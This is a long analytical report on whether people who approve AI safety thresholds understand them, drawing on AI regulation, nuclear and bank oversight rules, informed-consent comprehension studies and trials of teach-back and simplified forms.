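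Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

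Article 26 comes closest to requiring organisations to verify overseers' competence, because they can hardly know that an overseer is competent without checking somehow. But the Act doesn't specify how to check, and it sets no examination or pass mark. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, but it doesn't require anyone to check those two people.

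Both articles are about overseeing a particular system in use. They would cover an employee who monitors a hiring tool and perhaps an operator who sets its limits, but not an executive who approves a capability threshold for a general-purpose model.

The Act's wording and timetable have also been changing. Articles 14 and 26 were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also proposed replacing the duty in Article 4 with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. An organisation therefore needs the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version to know which duties apply to it.

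Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter commits them to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing serious risks, and to give the people responsible enough resources and access to information. The code also lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk within a company, including anonymous survey results showing that staff understand the company's safety framework. It does not specify whether staff should rate their own understanding or be tested on it. Self-ratings would measure only how well staff think they understand the framework, and neither kind of survey could identify a confused approver, because the responses are anonymous.

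California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds, how it reviews its protective measures when deciding on deployment, and the internal governance that ensures it does all this. The law does not specify what the people who make these decisions must know. However, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so if a company wrote a comprehension test for approvers into its framework, California could penalise it for skipping the test. The company could remove the test, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

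### Industries that test understanding

Other industries have gone further, although the ones with real examinations do not examine boards.

| Rule | Who has to understand | Test | Pass mark | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licence for senior nuclear reactor operators | The applicant | 100 multiple-choice questions, practical tasks and simulated emergencies | 80% on the written paper, including at least 70% on its 25 senior-level questions | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which may let the plant draft the questions |
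| US guidance on labels for nonprescription drugs | Ordinary consumers, including people who read poorly | Questions about the label, which participants can consult | A target for each important message, chosen in advance | The manufacturer, whose results the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews |
| US guidance on medical devices | At least 15 people from each distinct group of users | Simulated use, plus questions about safety information | No fixed score, but the manufacturer must investigate errors on critical tasks | The manufacturer, whose results the FDA reviews |
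| EU rules on banks' own credit-risk models | Directors and senior managers | No set test | None | Bank supervisors |

Bank rules are the closest match to approving AI safety settings, because they apply to executives and directors who sign off on models that other people built. Article 189 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation covers banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against bad loans. The board or one of its committees, along with senior management, must approve all material aspects of the rating process. They must have a general understanding of the rating systems and a detailed comprehension of the management reports on them, and senior managers must also have a good understanding of how the systems work.

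Unlike the AI companies' frameworks, this article legally requires approvers to understand what they approve. It sensibly requires directors to follow the reports in detail and managers to know the design. But it does not explain how a supervisor should tell whether a director's comprehension is detailed. The European Central Bank could ask about this when it interviews candidates for senior posts at large banks, though it interviews only some of them.

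In Britain, financial regulators must approve a person before they take up a senior management post at a bank. Banks must also certify at least once a year that staff in certain other important jobs are fit for them, which includes being competent. The bank makes that judgement itself, so the certificate's reliability depends on how well the bank assesses people.

In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, that called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need incentives to object and enough standing in the bank for others to listen. Under the guidance, the test of their understanding was whether they found faults and got them corrected, rather than whether they passed an examination. JPMorgan still approved a flawed risk model less than a year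 later, shortly before its large trading loss of 2012.

The nuclear licence is the clearest example of a duty to verify. Federal regulations list the topics that the written examination for senior operators must sample, including the plant's operating limits "and their bases", meaning the reasons for the limits. A candidate therefore has to know more than the highest permitted temperature or pressure, and may have to work out whether a combination of faults breaches a limit and what the crew must do next. The Commission's examination standards require at least half of the questions to test comprehension or analysis rather than memory. For the file-deletion penalty, the equivalent would be questions about the 500-point job rather than about the number 100.

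In the simulator, examiners watch candidates deal with failing instruments and a major accident. This test catches people who know a limit but fail to notice when the plant reaches it. After passing, operators must still take an operating test every year and another written exam in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. An AI company's thresholds may change more often than that. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

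It is harder to establish how well the examination predicts an operator's later performance, because serious accidents are rare and people who fail never run a reactor, so researchers cannot compare them with those who pass. The Commission relies mainly on the examination's content, drawing questions from catalogues of the knowledge and abilities the job requires. Evidence from other occupations is moderately encouraging. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated a correlation of 0.40 between job-knowledge test scores and performance at work, one of the highest among the selection methods they compared. Still, that correlation accounts for only about 16% of the variation in performance. Employers could also regularly rate performance in those jobs, whereas a director may approve a few thresholds a year and learn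 much later, if ever, whether the decision was right.

In the FDA's studies of drug labels, the manufacturer rewrites the label if too many people misunderstand it, whereas a candidate who fails the nuclear examination does not get a licence. The FDA's 2010 guidance on these studies recommends questions in which participants apply the label to an imaginary person. For example, a researcher might describe someone with a stomach ulcer and ask whether that person should take the drug, rather than ask which conditions rule it out. Manufacturers set the target score for each message according to the medical consequences of misunderstanding it, so a warning about a fatal interaction needs a higher score than advice on storage.

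The FDA's 2016 guidance on medical devices recommends leaving a gap between training and testing, because users forget some of what they learn before they need it. Directors who answer questions immediately after a briefing remember more than they will months later, when a model approaches the threshold.

The FDA treats three questions about drug labels separately: whether consumers understand the label, whether they correctly decide if the drug is suitable for them, and whether they use it properly at home. Manufacturers may have to run additional studies to answer the second and third. A company could similarly test whether readers of its briefing papers understood a threshold, but it would need other evidence, such as a rehearsal, to learn whether its executives would stop a release when a model crossed it.

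## Surveys of what patients and trial participants understand after signing a consent form

A person who approves AI safety settings is in a similar position to a patient who signs a form agreeing to join a trial that other people designed. Informed consent is a voluntary decision by someone who has received and understood the relevant information, including the risks and alternatives. Researchers generally have to obtain it in writing before they enrol anyone. Since about 1980, researchers have also tested many of the people who signed to find out what they understood. These tests have probably produced the largest body of data on people who sign without understanding.

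### Three decades of results

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 of these studies in a meta-analysis. Some studies tested more than one group, so the analysis covers 135 groups of between 8 and 1,789 people. The table gives the pooled estimate of the share of participants who understood each part of what they had agreed to, with a 95% confidence interval.

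| What participants had to understand | Share who understood | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
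| Their information was confidential | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Success was uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| The use of a placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Randomisation means that chance decides which treatment a participant gets, and a placebo is an inactive treatment made to look like the real one. Participants understood their freedom to leave far more often than they understood randomisation, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. The evidence on risk is less clear, because the share who understood the risks is only nine percentage points below the share who knew they could leave, and those intervals overlap. But when participants had to name a risk, the gap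 was 21 points.

Part of the gap may exist because some answers are easier to guess than others. Someone who has read nothing might guess that patients are free to leave a trial, but few people would guess that their treatment is chosen at random. The figures also come from different sets of studies, 79 for withdrawal and 15 for placebo, so they don't show how many people understood everything. If the same people had answered every question, at most 52% could have understood everything, and the true share could be much lower.

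The parts that participants found hardest are the ones most like a safety setting. Someone who approves a penalty of 100 accepts that some of the system's actions may cause harm, without knowing which. If approvers resemble trial participants, more directors will know that they can delay a release than will know how much harm a threshold allows. The comparison is loose because none of the components in the table is specifically about how likely a harm is, and a person can misunderstand how researchers allocate treatments but still understand what a 1% risk is.

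Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement over 30 years in participants' understanding of any component of informed consent. They suggest that comprehension may have reached its maximum, that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that the analysis could not detect a real improvement.

### Why other reviews report different figures

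Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, report bleaker results. They searched 4,263 articles and kept 14, leaving out interviews, studies that asked only whether people felt informed, and studies that did not make their questionnaire available. They did not combine the results, so the review gives a range for each component. The share who understood randomisation ranges from 10% in a study of rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96% in one group in an American study for an HIV vaccine trial. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, only 7% understood the side effects.

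The review concludes that only a small minority of patients understood placebos, randomisation and risks. This is too general, because its table shows that about half or more of the participants understood randomisation in most of the studies that tested it. The discussion also presents two of Tam and colleagues' figures as the review's own results (69.6% of participants understood the study's purpose, and 54.9% could name a risk).

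The two reviews disagree mainly because one averages results and the other does not. An average of 52% for randomisation could include some studies near 10% and others above 90%. Tam and colleagues also included interviews and had many more studies, so a few very low results had less influence. The delay between consent and testing also varied widely. One Canadian study in both reviews tested people two months to five years after they consented. Its low scores for placebo, 13% to 49% depending on the trial, may partly reflect forgetting.

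A larger update cannot settle the disagreement, because its publisher has retracted it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, reported on 117 studies with 22,118 participants and put understanding of placebos at 4.8%. According to PLOS One's *Retraction* (2025), the article was one of a series of submissions that raised concerns about manipulation of the publication process, and those concerns cast doubt on the validity and origin of its results. Its figures are therefore not evidence for either side, but researchers still cite it, including Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*.

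Some studies reverse the usual pattern, with fewer participants understanding their right to withdraw than the risks. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* found that 27% of people in a malnutrition survey in a conflict-affected part of Ethiopia understood that they could withdraw, while 47% understood the risks. Tam and colleagues also found less understanding of the right to withdraw in low-income countries, and they suggest that patients there may not dare to leave for fear of their doctor's disapproval. Similarly, an engineer who doubts that the company would tolerate a refusal might say, perhaps correctly, that approval is not optional.

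Comprehension can also be high. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, 86% of 884 participants answered at least five of seven questions correctly. However, a participant could reach that pass mark while getting the most important question wrong.

### Mistaking research for treatment

Some participants know the facts about a trial but mistake its purpose. A doctor treating a patient tries to choose what is best for that patient, whereas a trial follows a plan designed to answer a scientific question. Therapeutic misconception is the failure to appreciate this difference. Appelbaum and colleagues introduced the term in 1982 after interviewing psychiatric patients, and researchers had still not agreed on a definition 25 years later (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007, *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*). Tam and colleagues define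 it narrowly as being unaware that success is uncertain, which was true of about 38% of participants.

People can use the right words and still have the misconception. *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* reports an interview with a patient who knew that a computer would select the treatment at random. The patient then explained that staff would enter details of the patient's condition and the computer would work out which treatment was more appropriate. This patient would presumably have answered correctly if asked only whether a computer allocates treatments at random. A health professional in the same study described patients who agreed to join a trial and then asked which treatment the professional would pick for them.

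Participants can also know that a trial is research but misjudge the odds. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes this as therapeutic misestimation, the bioethicists Horng and Grady's term for greatly overestimating the chance of benefit or underestimating the chance of harm. Horng and Grady hold that therapeutic misconception is always an ethical problem, while how much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on the patient. For example, greatly underestimating the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips is a more serious mistake for a professional violinist than for most other patients.

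Approvers of AI settings could make both kinds of error, and each kind needs a different correction. An approver who thinks that a penalty of 100 forbids harmful acts has misunderstood what a penalty is, since it only counts against those acts. Another may know this but think that the penalty allows a risk of 1 in 1,000 when it allows 1 in 100. Whether that tenfold error matters depends on what the system does.

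### How the method of testing changes the result

Asking people to rate their own understanding usually gives higher results than other measures. Emanuel and colleagues gave 334 healthy American adults one of three versions of a consent form for a stroke drug trial, then asked them 14 questions without letting them look back at it. Overall, 95% felt well informed or very well informed, and the average score was 71%, or about ten questions out of 14. Among people who read the long version, which a drug company had used in a real trial, 93% felt well informed but only 31% could identify the drug's most common risk.

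The average score ranged from 66% to 79% across versions of the form, while the share of readers who felt well informed stayed between 93% and 96%. A company that judged the forms by asking readers how informed they felt could hardly have told the best from the worst.

Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, tested 275 adults in Romania on an imaginary diagnostic procedure. People who felt they understood more tended to score higher, but with many exceptions (the correlation was 0.35). In the Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 51% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but 14% scored high on the test. Self-ratings can also help to identify passages that readers find hard, according to *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent*.

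Questions with fixed answers reduce this problem but allow guessing. If half of a group knows the answer to a true-or-false question and the rest guess, about 75% will get it right. Three of the 14 studies in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review used true-or-false questions, including the one behind the 96% figure for randomisation. Tam and colleagues found that participants who had to answer in their own words did worse on questions about the study's purpose, its voluntary nature and the freedom to withdraw, and were less likely to name a risk. The analysis found no effect of question type for randomisation.

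The most widely used test of consent is the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), which has two separately scored parts. Part A tests understanding by asking participants whether they agree with statements about their trial, and Part B asks them to rate their own understanding. *Participants’ understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures*, which used a Japanese version, reports that a correct answer in Part A earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns 0, and that the total score is the average of 16 answers.

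A score of 75 could therefore mean twelve right answers and four wrong ones, or eight right answers and eight "unsure". The difference matters when someone is about to approve a safety setting, because a person who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help, as an unsure person might.

An average score can also hide an error that nearly everyone makes. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences* used the QuIC with 15 participants in research on diabetes in pregnancy. All 15 knew that they had joined a trial, but 13 wrongly agreed that all of its treatments were standard for their condition, and the other two were unsure. Some may have understood "standard" differently from the question's writers, and an interviewer could have checked this by asking them.

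The QuIC is popular, but a recent review found little evidence for its quality. In *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) examined 148 studies and rated the evidence for the QuIC's reliability and validity as low, because its developers had tested only a few of its properties. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* notes that two earlier reviews had praised the QuIC's development and validation compared with those of other tools. Faisal and colleagues suggest that researchers may choose the QuIC for convenience, as it takes about seven minutes.

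Only three tools earned a high rating from Faisal and colleagues, and each has limits:

- The Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire takes about 22 minutes. An interviewer reads the questions aloud in the participant's language, and some require the participant to complete an answer. Its developers tested it mainly in the Gambia, among people with low literacy.
- The Participatory and Informed Consent measure takes about 56 minutes. A researcher goes through a recording or transcript of the conversation about joining the trial and scores what the recruiter explained separately from what the participant appeared to understand.
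- The Process and Quality of Informed Consent tool scores how well someone conducts the consent conversation. Its developers tested it on scripted videos with actors, so a high score doesn't establish that a real participant understood.

Faisal and colleagues also found that studies of "understanding" measured different things, including comprehension, recall, perception and satisfaction. Only twelve of the 148 studies tested people before they gave consent, when there was still time to correct a misunderstanding.

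### Comparing patients with AI approvers

Patients in trials accept a risk to themselves, usually once and often while ill, whereas people who approve AI safety settings repeatedly accept risks for others and have staff to advise them. The percentages in Tam and colleagues' table therefore poorly predict how executives would score on questions about a risk threshold.

Illness only partly explains why participants misunderstand what they have agreed to. Tam and colleagues found that critically ill participants were less likely to understand a study's nature and benefits or to name a risk. They found no such effect for randomisation or for general understanding of risks and side effects, although a larger analysis might have. Healthy volunteers in Emanuel and colleagues' study also made many mistakes. Therapeutic misconception probably does depend on being a patient, because people who are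 ill expect doctors to act for their benefit. There is therefore less reason to expect an exact equivalent among people who approve AI safety settings.

Some people in these studies did consent on behalf of others. Parents or guardians made up 34 of the 135 cohorts in Tam and colleagues' analysis. In *Social Determinants of Health and Informed Consent Comprehension*, parents who had consented to cancer trials for their children averaged 73 on questions about risks and benefits if they had adequate health literacy, and 63 if they did not. Caring about the person at risk evidently doesn't guarantee understanding. But these parents were under great strain, and a director deciding for strangers may be calmer but less motivated to study the details.

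Approvers may also need to understand more than patients do, because they accept risk for other people. A patient may reasonably trust a doctor and skip the details because the patient bears the consequences, but an approver cannot make that choice for the people an AI system might harm, most of whom will never see the setting.

Approving settings repeatedly could help approvers understand them. The consent surveys mostly cover a single decision, so they provide little evidence on whether people who sign often get better at understanding what they sign. Regular work on the subject should at least slow forgetting. Tam and colleagues found that participants were less likely to name a risk the later researchers tested them.

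The effect of expert advice, which patients also receive, is harder to predict. Tam and colleagues could not assess whether longer discussions or the presence of a nurse helped, because too few studies had recorded them. People can also rely on advice instead of understanding the decision themselves, as with the cancer patients who expected staff to choose a treatment for them. A director who approves settings because the safety team is competent may usually be right, but will not catch the team's mistakes.

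Approvers' education may be their greatest advantage. Tam and colleagues linked less education to poorer understanding of randomisation and placebos, and *Reducing therapeutic misconception* found less of the misconception among people with more education. In Emanuel and colleagues' study, people with postgraduate or professional degrees had about 30% higher odds of a high score. But Tănase and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without a university education.

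Education does not guarantee understanding either. In a South Korean study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review, 71% of participants had been to college, but only half of all participants understood randomisation. In an American study of cancer patients in the same review, 37% had at least a bachelor's degree, but only 20% of all participants understood that the treatment's benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risk.

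There is very little evidence on professionals. Tănase and colleagues' sample included 23 people who worked in health care, and they averaged 6.2 out of 8, slightly below the 6.9 of everyone else. The group was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the result does not establish that professionals understand consent forms less well. None of these surveys tested people whose job is to approve risks to the public, so we cannot infer from them how often an executive or engineer signs for a safety setting without understanding it.

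## Trials of teach-back and other ways to improve understanding before consent

Clinicians often end a consent conversation by inviting questions and then asking for consent. Patients who have misunderstood something without realising it won't know to ask about it. In teach-back, the clinician asks patients to explain the decision in their own words, corrects any mistakes and asks them to explain it again.

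Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, recommend that clinicians begin teach-back with a statement such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that it sounds less like an exam. Clinicians then listen, fill the gaps and ask again until the patient's explanation is adequate. In a script from *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a surgeon asks the patient to state the risks and benefits of gallbladder surgery and the alternatives to it. The surgeon corrects the answer, asks for all three again, and only then asks for consent.

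The exchange could be just as short for a safety setting. Suppose an engineer has told a board member that the file-sorting agent loses 100 points for each wrongful deletion. "I want to check that I explained this well," says the engineer. "Could you tell me in your own words what the penalty will do?" The board member replies that it will stop the agent from deleting files that people want. "It won't always stop the agent," says the engineer. "The agent loses points for those deletions, but it still gains if a job earns more points than the penalty takes away. How would you put it now?" The board member says the agent will lose points for a wrongful deletion but will still gain overall if the job earns enough. If the engineer had only asked for questions, the misunderstanding would probably have gone unnoticed.

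This exchange taught the board member something and let the engineer test what the board member understood. The trials below measure the teaching, by comparing how patients who did and did not receive teach-back answered a separate questionnaire. A higher average in the teach-back group shows that teach-back helped patients learn, but not whether a clinician can tell from a patient's explanation if that patient understands. An organisation would need to know the latter before using teach-back to check its approvers.

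### Two reviews of consent trials

*Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 52 controlled trials in which patients consented to medical or surgical procedures. The trials compared 60 interventions to improve understanding with the usual consent process. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 such interventions for consent to research. The table shows how many interventions of each type produced a statistically significant improvement.

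| Type of intervention | Consent to treatment | Consent to research |
|---|---|---|
| Extra written material or a rewritten form | 6 of 14 (43%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| Video, pictures or other media | 15 of 27 (56%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Interactive programs and apps | 11 of 13 (85%) | No separate category |
| Longer discussion | No separate category | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Test with feedback, or teach-back | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
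| Several types combined | 2 of 3 (67%) | No separate category |
| Other | No separate category | 2 of 7 (29%) |

Teach-back and testing succeeded in every trial in the review, but there were only three. Across the same review, 37 of the 60 interventions (62%) succeeded. If teach-back and testing had that same chance of success in each trial, they would succeed in all three about 23% of the time.

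Glaser and colleagues also grouped the interventions in the review by whether patients took an active part, and this comparison is more persuasive. All eight interactive interventions with a test or teach-back improved understanding, compared with seven of the nine other interactive ones and 23 of the 43 in which patients only read, watched or listened. Eight out of eight would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. Some of these eight were computer programs that made patients answer a question correctly before moving on, so the benefit may come from answering questions rather than from talking to a clinician.

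The trials were weak. Glaser and colleagues judged that 44% of the studies had a high risk of bias in how they measured comprehension, and had some concerns about the rest. Commonly, patients or staff knew who was getting the extra help, more than a tenth of the participants had no results, or researchers had not registered their plans in advance. About four in five studies used an unvalidated questionnaire. Interactive programs did about as well in the less biased trials (six of seven succeeded) as in the most biased ones (five of six), which is somewhat reassuring.

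Nishimura and colleagues ranked the methods differently for research consent, placing rewritten forms and longer discussions highest. They combined results from 22 interventions by expressing each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. Rewritten forms raised scores by 1.73 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.47). Longer discussions also raised scores, but the size of the effect is unclear because the abstract gives 0.53 and the main text gives 1.03. Multimedia raised scores by about 0.3, which was not statistically significant.

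Rewritten consent forms improved understanding more in simulations, where people imagined joining a study, than in real studies, while longer discussions helped more in real studies. People who approve AI safety settings make real decisions, so the evidence for discussion is probably more relevant to them, although it comes from only a few trials.

The two reviews' findings on testing differ less than they appear to in the table. Both unsuccessful interventions in Nishimura and colleagues' review came from one preliminary study of people with schizophrenia, and the successful one came from a 1983 study that repeatedly tested elderly volunteers. These results are weak evidence of how testing would work with executives or engineers.

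### Three trials before surgery or injections

The largest of the three trials behind the perfect score found only a small benefit. Fink and colleagues (2010), in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*, studied 575 patients awaiting elective surgery at seven American veterans' hospitals. All went through a computer-guided consent process. Just before patients in a randomly chosen group signed, the software also prompted the clinician to question them about key information and explain it again if necessary.

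Patients then answered between 23 and 26 questions about their operation. Those who had repeated the information back averaged 71.4% and the others 68.2%, a difference of less than one correct answer per patient. The difference was larger for surgery on the arteries of the neck, at 73.4% against 67.7%. Repeat-back added 2.6 minutes to the consent process. Patients took the test straight afterwards, so the trial could not show whether this small gain lasted.

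A Finnish trial in Glaser and colleagues' review found a much larger effect among 100 patients awaiting surgery for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spine that can press on nerves. Everyone received the usual briefing from a surgeon and a nurse, along with written material. One group also took a knowledge test, received a corrected copy and discussed it with a nurse by telephone. When they arrived at the hospital, these patients averaged 21.6 out of 27 on a true-or-false test, compared with 15.4 for the others. Nearly all of the gap remained six months later, when the averages were 20.3 and 14.6. Some of it may have come from practice with this kind of question.

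The third trial comes closest to using teach-back as a test. Its 99 patients were about to have injections in the spine. In the teach-back group, patients could not complete the consent process until they had repeated 12 key points to the doctor without a mistake. They then averaged 7.4 out of 10 on a short multiple-choice test, compared with 5.5 for patients who went through the usual process. A third group, which looked at diagrams of the same 12 points instead, averaged 7.3. The trial had a high risk of bias, but the marks lost by the teach-back group give some reason to doubt that repeating the points correctly shows understanding.

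In the three trials, the extra conversation took an average of 2.3, 2.6 and 21 minutes per patient. Even 21 minutes would be a short time to spend on a safety setting that will govern millions of actions.

### What teach-back has done elsewhere in medicine

Hospitals and clinics also use teach-back to explain medicines, diets and care at home, but reviews differ on how well it works. Talevski and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, found that 95% of studies reported that the method was effective. But Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, report that a 2026 meta-analysis of randomised trials by Vick and colleagues found no consistent effect on knowledge. The 95% figure covers many different outcomes and counts small and large benefits equally, so the meta-analysis is a better guide to whether people learn more.

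Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials with parents and other caregivers. As with approvers, someone else bears the consequences of caregivers' mistakes. The clearest benefit was that caregivers measured children's medicines more accurately. There was weaker evidence that they knew more about the medicines. Most of the trials combined teach-back with other help, such as plain language, pictures or a demonstration, so it is hard to tell which part worked.

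One of the nine trials did isolate the effect of teach-back. All 85 caregivers received the same illustrated advice about how much toothpaste to use for a young child, and about half of them also did teach-back. The amounts the teach-back group then put on the brush were not significantly closer to the recommended amount than the other group's.

Teach-back can also make patients feel they understand more without increasing what they know. In *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, a feasibility study with stroke patients, those who had received teach-back reported a better understanding of their medication information a week later than other patients did. But the two groups did not differ significantly in what they knew about changes to their medicines, either then or after three months. The survey in the surgical study that supplied the gallbladder script,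 *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, could not have detected this problem because it measured only how informed patients felt. It asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I was adequately informed about alternatives to surgery".

People who already read health information easily may gain less from teach-back. *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, which tested the method on a telephone helpline, found no overall effect on secondary outcomes such as callers' confidence in managing their problem, but it found signs of a benefit among callers with inadequate health literacy. Most executives and engineers read well, but a board member may know as little about penalty parameters as a patient does about surgery.

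### Shorter and simpler documents

Rewriting the document is cheaper than training people to hold better conversations. Emanuel and colleagues compared three versions of a consent form in a trial and found that the middle-length one worked best.

| Form | Words | US school grade needed to read it | Average score | Readers who identified the drug's most common risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 21 pages | 7,080 | Just below 11th | 65.7% | 31.1% |
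| Medium, 14 pages | 3,941 | Below 6th | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| Short, 3 pages | 1,376 | Below 6th | 69.3% | 57.3% |

Readers of the medium form answered nearly two more of the 14 questions correctly than readers of the long form. The medium form was shorter, used simpler words, and put risks in tables and clinic visits on a timeline, so the trial cannot show which change mattered most. The short form, which followed an FDA template, was as easy to read as the medium form, but its readers did not score significantly better than readers of the long form. They were also the most likely to want more information about the study's procedures, so simple language evidently isn't enough if the document leaves out too much.

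These readers were healthy people imagining a decision. MDedge's *Simplifying consent forms doesn't affect patient comprehension* reports that in START, a real international trial, researchers cut the consent form by almost 70%, to 1,821 words, and found no significant difference in comprehension. Mailing the form to patients in advance and explaining the study to them in person did help. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which Krishnamurti and Argo let potential participants decide which information was most relevant and cut a consent form by 86%. The 118 asthma patients in the study understood the shorter form just as well.

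Companies could therefore probably shorten their briefing papers considerably without reducing approvers' understanding. A 65-page chapter on misaligned models is an obvious candidate, but Emanuel and colleagues' results suggest that a three-page summary might be too short. Participants in these studies also had to understand only the information in the consent form, whereas a director may need the details to notice that something is wrong.

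### Repeating the words without understanding them

The board member's second answer about the penalty repeated the engineer's correction almost word for word, which anyone with a good short-term memory could have done. Asking people to use their own words makes it harder to answer from memory alone, but a person can rephrase a sentence without seeing what follows from it.

Written tests have the same weakness if their questions reuse the wording of the document. Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025), in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, tested 175 patients and caregivers at a children's hospital in Toronto. Participants read a form or watched a video about a registry of patients with juvenile arthritis, then answered 11 factual questions and one that required them to infer whether they were eligible to take part. They got about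 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% of them answered the inference question correctly. The results were almost the same for the video and the form.

The inference question was true-or-false, so guessing would have produced about 50%, and many participants must have drawn the same wrong conclusion. They may have assumed that the hospital would not explain a registry to people who could not join it, which would be reasonable in ordinary life. The result shows that people can know the facts and still fail to apply them to their own case, although a single question cannot show how common such errors are.

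Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires may measure recall rather than comprehension, but note that the two are correlated and hard to separate. Asking about a new case makes them easier to separate. For example, the engineer could ask what the objective favours in the 500-point job, which the board member could not answer just by repeating the correction.

### Whether the gains last

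Many consent trials test people within an hour, so they cannot show what an approver would remember months after a briefing. In a trial of a hysterectomy video, reviewed by Glaser and colleagues, patients who watched the video learned more at first, but six weeks later both groups' scores had returned to their starting levels. An app for people awaiting a kidney transplant, with quizzes between chapters, gave its users an advantage of almost 7 points out of 31, which fell to about 3 points on a later test.

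Quizzes do not always have a lasting benefit. *Computer based programmed instruction did not improve the knowledge* reports a randomised trial of 150 people with type 2 diabetes. Four of the five groups answered a multiple-choice question after each piece of information and immediately received an explanation of the answer. Two weeks later, these groups knew no more about the medication than the fifth group.

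Retention was better in other studies. The Finnish patients kept their advantage for six months. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a nurse-led programme in which heart failure patients still knew more after 90 days. *‘Teach-back’ is a simple communication tool that improves disease knowledge*, a pilot randomised trial with hepatitis B patients, also reports better retention. The Finnish and heart failure patients discussed the material with a nurse, which may be why they remembered it longer. But the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Testing people again later is a simpler precaution.

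### Staff who think they are using teach-back

Teach-back can only work if people use it. Seely and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which doctors in training believed they used teach-back to confirm patients' understanding 60% of the time, but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After a training session, the figure rose to 53%, so the problem is partly fixable.

A company that asked its engineers whether they had checked the board's understanding could get an equally misleading answer. It would do better to record the questions and answers. Software can also remind people to ask, as it did in the trial of 575 surgical patients. The small effect in that trial suggests that a reminder does not guarantee a useful conversation.

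### Better understanding, same decision

Better comprehension has rarely changed what people decide. In the trial of surgical patients, repeat-back did not change ratings of the quality of decision making. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, the form people understood best did not significantly change their willingness to join the study. Nishimura and colleagues found that, with one exception, attempts to improve understanding left recruitment to real studies unchanged or increased it.

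The interventions may have helped people make the same choice for better reasons, and the trials gave them little cause to choose differently, so these results don't show that comprehension makes no practical difference. Glaser and colleagues included only procedures that were necessary or that doctors had recommended, so even a patient who understood one perfectly would usually agree to it. Some evidence also suggests that teach-back can change behaviour when the task depends directly on the information, as with the caregivers who measured medicines more accurately.

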